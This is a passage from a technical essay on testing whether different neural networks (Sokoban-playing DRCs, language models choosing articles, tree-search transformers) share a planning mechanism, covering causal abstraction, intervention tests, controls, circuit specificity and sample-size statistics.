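| Evaluates or prunes plans | Pruning causally shown, no separate score found | Untested | Absent in the tree transformer on short paths | Untested |

The first two rows are nearly full, but this is weak evidence for a common mechanism. The definition of a plan representation requires both functions, so these networks are in the table because they passed tests for them.

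At most, the table supports the claim that the networks share a very coarse algorithm, such as "form a later step and let it influence the present one". It doesn't show that they represent the same information, since a box's route has little in common with a rhyme. It also doesn't show that they share an implementation, because nobody has matched the parts of one network to the parts of another. The last three rows could support a more detailed claim, but five of their twelve entries are untested.

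### A causal model with three variables

To go further, researchers need predictions that they can test in every network. Causal abstraction offers a way to do this. A minimal planning algorithm has a goal $G$, a planned step $P$ and a present action $A$. If $S$ is the current situation, then

$$P = f(G,S), \qquad A = g(P,S).$$

The goal affects the action only through the planned step. This rules out a network that chooses its action directly from the goal and represents the later step as a by-product.

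The variables would map onto three of the networks as follows.

| Variable | DRC playing Sokoban | Language model choosing an article | Transformer searching a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Channels that mark the targets | Activations for "handles financial records" | The goal node, at the final position |
| Planned step | Box-movement channels on squares beyond the box | Features for "accountant" at the word "is" | A node partway between the goal and the next step |
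| Present action | The next push | "a" or "an" | The next node |

The planned step has to come after the current action. In the DRC, the mapping therefore leaves out the square the box is on, because changing the direction stored there is almost the same as changing the next push. The mapping also has to specify the layer, the tick, and the shift and sign of each channel. The sign matters because, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, one of the "down" channels in their network becomes strongly negative where a box will go down. For a transformer, the mapping specifies the layer, the token position and the feature or direction.

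In Leela, the third move's target square could serve as the planned step and the first move as the action. But nobody has found a representation of the goal, so researchers could test only the link from the planned step to the action.

### Results that would confirm or refute the match

Suppose a Sokoban box can reach three targets. To reach X or Y, the player first pushes the box right, then up for X or down for Y. To reach Z, the player pushes it down from the start. The article task offers similar choices, since "accountant" and "auditor" both need "an" but "biologist" needs "a". In the table, the network starts with a plan for X or for "accountant".

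| Change inside the network | Prediction | Sokoban | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a plan that needs a different action | The action and the later step both change | Plan for Z: the first push goes down | "a biologist" |
| Insert a plan that needs the same action | Only the later step changes | Plan for Y: the first push still goes right, but the box later turns down | "an auditor" |
| Replace the goal but hold the plan fixed | The action stays the same | Goal Z, plan for X: the first push goes right | A description of a biologist, but still "an" |
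| Replace the goal and let the plan respond | The action and the later step both change | Goal Z: the first push goes down | "a biologist" |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. If inserting "auditor" changed the article, the edit might be disrupting the model, or the chosen activations might encode the article itself. If inserting "biologist" left the article unchanged, the model probably wouldn't be using the planned noun to choose the article.

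The third row tests whether the goal has another route to the action. Let $E_{\text{free}}$ be the change in the original action's log odds when researchers replace the goal, and $E_{\text{held}}$ the change when they also hold the plan fixed. The share of the effect that passes through the plan is

$$M = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{held}}}{E_{\text{free}}}.$$

If replacing the goal lowers the log odds by 4, but by only 1 when the plan is held fixed, then $M$ is 75%. A low $M$ would refute the model even if the planned step had some influence.

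Networks can also undo an edit by recomputing the plan. A DRC receives the board as input before every move, and a language model can attend to the description again after it has written the article. To prevent this, Bush and colleagues blocked the short route again at every step, but marked the start of the long route only until the player or box had taken it. A comparison across architectures would need a similar rule for how long each edit lasts. Otherwise, one network might seem not to use its plan only because it had more chances to restore it.

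The action should also depend on the situation, so the same plan can lead to different actions. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering Qwen-3 with features for a planned noun often made it write the noun, but rarely made it write "a" or "an". The three-variable model would predict this if the surrounding text didn't call for an article.

### Adding detail to the model

Passing these tests would establish only that the networks share the coarse algorithm. A more detailed model replaces the single planned step with a chain from $P_k$, nearest the goal, to $P_1$, nearest the present:

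$$P_k = f(G,S), \qquad P_i = h(P_{i+1},S), \qquad A = g(P_1,S).$$

In a network that works back from its goal, replacing $P_3$ should change $P_2$, $P_1$ and the action, but not $P_4$. In a network that extends its plan forwards, the change should instead spread from $P_3$ to $P_4$. The DRC extends paths in both directions, so the change could spread both ways.

A third version would add a plan that competes with the first. Strengthening one plan should then weaken the other, and blocking the connections between them should leave both active.

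The existing evidence suggests that a DRC might pass all three versions, a tree-searching transformer might pass the first two, and a model choosing an article might pass only the first. Researchers could then report the level of detail at which two architectures stop matching, which would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether they share a mechanism.

### Networks that should fail

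A test of planning should fail on networks that perform well without planning. Otherwise, it might only be measuring skill.

Finding a planner and a non-planner of equal skill is difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solves 99.3% of Boxoban's unfiltered levels and their ResNet solves 97.9%, but on hard levels the figures fall to 42.8% and 26.2%. Comparing the two on levels that both solve would control for skill, but the ResNet is a poor example of a non-planner because Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in their own ResNet.

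Researchers could also train a DRC only on levels it can solve by pushing each box towards the nearest target. That network wouldn't need to plan, although it still might. Researchers can be more certain about networks they construct themselves. Sun and Toneva wrote their six known algorithms in RASP, a programming language they used to build matching transformers. A similar set for planning could include one transformer that climbs a tree from the goal, one that merges paths and one that looks up the answer in a table. The table network should fail even the coarse test, and a more detailed test should distinguish the other two.

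Early checkpoints provide a further comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the kernels through which movement directions compete for a square. The kernels were close to zero for the first 10 million training steps but showed the full pattern by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. A test for competing plans should therefore be negative on the early checkpoints and positive on the later ones. The early network also plays worse, so this comparison cannot replace one between equally skilled networks.

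Untrained networks are another control, because they show how much of a score comes from the mapping itself. If the trained network scores $s$ and the control scores $s_0$, a simple correction is

$$C = \frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

The correction also works for controls that add random vectors to a trained network, as Bush and colleagues did. For the box's route, $C$ is 0.36 in the DRC's first layer and 0.80 in the third. The first layer's success rates were 56.2% for the intervention and 31.5% for the random control.

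Controls that use random vectors need enough repetitions to give a precise average. Bush and colleagues used five sets of random vectors, and for the player's route in the first layer, the success rates had a standard deviation of 32.7 percentage points. The standard error of the average was therefore about 15 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take roughly 120 sets.

### Choosing the mapping in advance

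Researchers can also produce a match by trying many mappings and keeping the best one. Maar and colleagues, for example, used the layer and position where steering had the largest intended effect. This makes sense for finding out whether any position works, but in a comparison it could favour models with more layers. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the layer and position on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

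Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the word "is" and either promoted the planned word or its beginning, or had the planned word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. This rule doesn't depend on the outcome of an intervention. The automatic labeling of Sokoban channels is similar, because it selects channels that predict later movements.

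The type of mapping should also be as similar as possible across networks. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier Sokoban probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which made interventions based on those probes less effective. If researchers used a probe on one architecture and individual channels on another, they could mistake the difference in method for a difference between the networks.

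### Consistency and specificity

Even with a fixed mapping, a circuit might apply to only a few examples or matter for every task the network performs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for both problems in five language models on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification.

For each task, they first found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by ranking the model's parts by estimated influence and keeping the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of parts found in at least half of these individual circuits. They measured consistency, which they call reuse, as the average share of an individual circuit's parts that belong to the task's circuit.

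For example, suppose four inputs give the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, c, f}. Parts a, b and c each appear at least twice, so they form the task's circuit. They make up all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 75%.

To check that a circuit mattered, Li and Subramani compared the effect of ablating it with that of ablating randomly chosen parts of the same number and type. To check that it was specific to its task, they compared it with the circuits for the other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, the specificity gap is

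$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the circuits of other tasks.

| Parts ranked | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
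| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG and RelP quickly estimate the results of activation patching. With either method, circuits made of whole components were consistent but barely specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but inconsistent. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

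In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. A survey that compared planning circuits at this level could easily find machinery that the models use for everything, not just planning. Li and Subramani raise the same concern about earlier studies that treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, including Merullo and colleagues' work on GPT-2 medium.

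At the component level, changing the method used to find a circuit altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing published circuits found with different methods would therefore be weak evidence of whether two networks plan alike.

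For planning, consistency would mean that the same parts carry the plan across many puzzles or couplets. Leela's individual heads may not meet this standard, since different heads matter in different kinds of puzzle. Specificity would mean that ablating those parts harms choices that depend on a later step more than equally difficult choices that don't. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that path channels matter more than other channels, but they didn't compare levels that need long plans with similarly difficult levels that don't.

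### How many networks are enough?

If researchers test $n$ networks and find the mechanism in all of them, they can calculate how rare it could be without making that result too surprising. If a proportion $p$ of all such networks have the mechanism, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in all four retrained Sokoban networks, which gives a lower bound of about 47%. The original network doesn't count as a fifth success, because they used it to develop the description they were testing. They checked only automatic labels and averaged kernels in the retrained networks, so the bound covers only those. If one of the four lacked competition between directions, the lower bound for that part of the mechanism would be about 25%.

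| Lower bound wanted | New networks needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |

A single failure raises the number of networks needed from 59 to 93. Showing that architecture makes a difference can take fewer networks than showing that a mechanism is nearly universal. If researchers trained four networks of each of two architectures and found the mechanism in all four of the first and none of the second, that result would occur by chance only once in 70 times.

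These calculations assume that the networks are independent samples from the population of interest. Fifty-nine DRC(3,3) networks trained with different seeds would be good evidence about DRC(3,3), but they would represent only one architecture.

Related language models raise the same problem. Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in all 23 of their models, but 22 of these were pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same 11 models. The 23 models therefore came from 12 pretrained ones, in four families. The lower bound is 88% if every model is counted as independent, 78% if each pretrained model is counted once, and 47% if each family is counted once, the same as for the four Sokoban networks.

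Even separately trained families may not be fully independent, because they train on much of the same public text. Developers also often use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models this way, and Meta used both pruning and distillation to make the smallest Llama 3.2 models from larger Llama models. If the larger model plans, the smaller one may have inherited its planning mechanism or learned to imitate the results.

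A common correction uses the correlation $\rho$ between networks in the same group. With $n$ networks in groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For example, 60 networks (five seeds for each of 12 architectures) would count as only about 14 independent networks if $\rho$ were 0.8. Adding an architecture would then be much more useful than adding another seed, although you would still need a few seeds per architecture to estimate $\rho$.

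### Which networks get studied

Published studies also give a biased sample, since researchers tend to look for plans where they expect to find them. Taufeeque and colleagues say they chose Sokoban because researchers agreed that a particular architecture planned there. In the main chess studies, researchers chose positions that seemed to require look-ahead. These are sensible ways to study how planning works, but they don't show how common it is.

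The bias gets worse if negative results are less likely to be published. Suppose researchers examine 20 networks and find planning in five. If they publish all five positive results but only three of the 15 negative ones, planning will seem to occur in 63% of networks (five of the eight published results), when the true figure is 25%.

A survey could avoid this by listing its tests and networks in advance, including networks that play badly, and reporting every result. It should also separate failures of the method, such as a missing transcoder, from failures to find planning.

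### Tools for comparing many networks

Much of this work remains difficult to automate. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that builds a circuit of transcoder features from a single prompt, displays it, and lets researchers change features to test their interpretation. The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools for feature circuits handled up to 2 billion.

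That limit excludes Gemma-3-27B, one of the few open models known to store a rhyme at the line break. The library also requires transcoders that someone else has already trained, and these often take up much more memory than the model. Maar and colleagues point out that training cross-layer transcoders even for a modest model can take days on an expensive GPU.

Transcoder circuits don't explain attention patterns, and they contain error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. If more of a circuit passes through error nodes in one model than in another, the models could appear to differ only because one has a worse transcoder.

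Researchers also have to work out what the features mean. A language model can suggest labels by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly, but Hanna and colleagues say it is an open question how best to evaluate such labels. Automatic labelling in Sokoban made mistakes even with a hand-labelled network to check against. To check the automatic labels, a survey could have people label a few networks of each architecture without seeing the automatic results.

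Working with ordinary neurons avoids the need for transcoders. Aryaman Arora and colleagues argue for this approach in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and Li and Subramani relied on their findings when they chose neurons over transcoder features. But the models they studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, and few neurons recurred across examples of a task. Neuron 500 in one model also has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another, so a comparison would have to match neurons by what they do.

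Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2024, could help with the matching because they can learn one set of features for the activations of two models. A shared feature would not by itself show that the models use it in the same way. If a feature for "accountant" were active in both, researchers could change it in each and compare the effects on the choice between "a" and "an". The method needs inputs that both models can process, so it could compare two language models or two Sokoban players, but not one of each.

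### Is an abstract match trivial?

Almost any system that prepares for the future has something like a goal, a planned step and a present action. Finding those three variables in both a Sokoban player and a language model might therefore reflect how general the description is more than any similarity between the networks. Sun and Toneva's trivial one-step abstraction shows that this problem is real. They also treat successful alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretation to be right.

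To count as evidence of a shared mechanism, a match has to predict the results of interventions that were not used to find it. The three-variable model makes at least one risky prediction of this kind. Replacing one plan with another that calls for the same first action should change only the later step. A network that chose its action directly from the goal would fail this test.

More detailed accounts make riskier predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that their network chooses whichever route connects first. This correctly predicted that giving a longer route a head start could make the network prefer it. They also suspect that the network estimates its future reward by counting active squares in the path channels. Since every move reduces the reward, adding a few active squares in an unused corner of the board should lower the estimate without changing the next push. As far as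 they report, nobody has tried this.

A mechanism found in one network can also be used to predict the behavior of another. The six-layer tree transformer can follow paths of up to five edges before it has to rely on other token positions. If an eight-layer version uses the same method, its limit should be seven. That number can't be derived from knowing only that both networks plan.

A shared account should also predict better than simpler alternatives. If it correctly predicts the outcomes of 85 of 100 new interventions, but a rule that ignores the planned step predicts 80, including the planned step improves accuracy only slightly. Researchers would need to choose many interventions for which the account and the rule predict different outcomes.

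This doesn't fully answer the objection, because two different algorithms can make the same predictions for every intervention tried. Méloux and colleagues found this even in tiny networks. But claims that span architectures allow a stricter test. Researchers could develop the account and the rule for finding planned steps on a few architectures, then write down their predictions for an architecture that none of them has examined. If they could find its planned steps by the same rule and redirect its behaviour as predicted, it would be hard to attribute the match only to a vague description.
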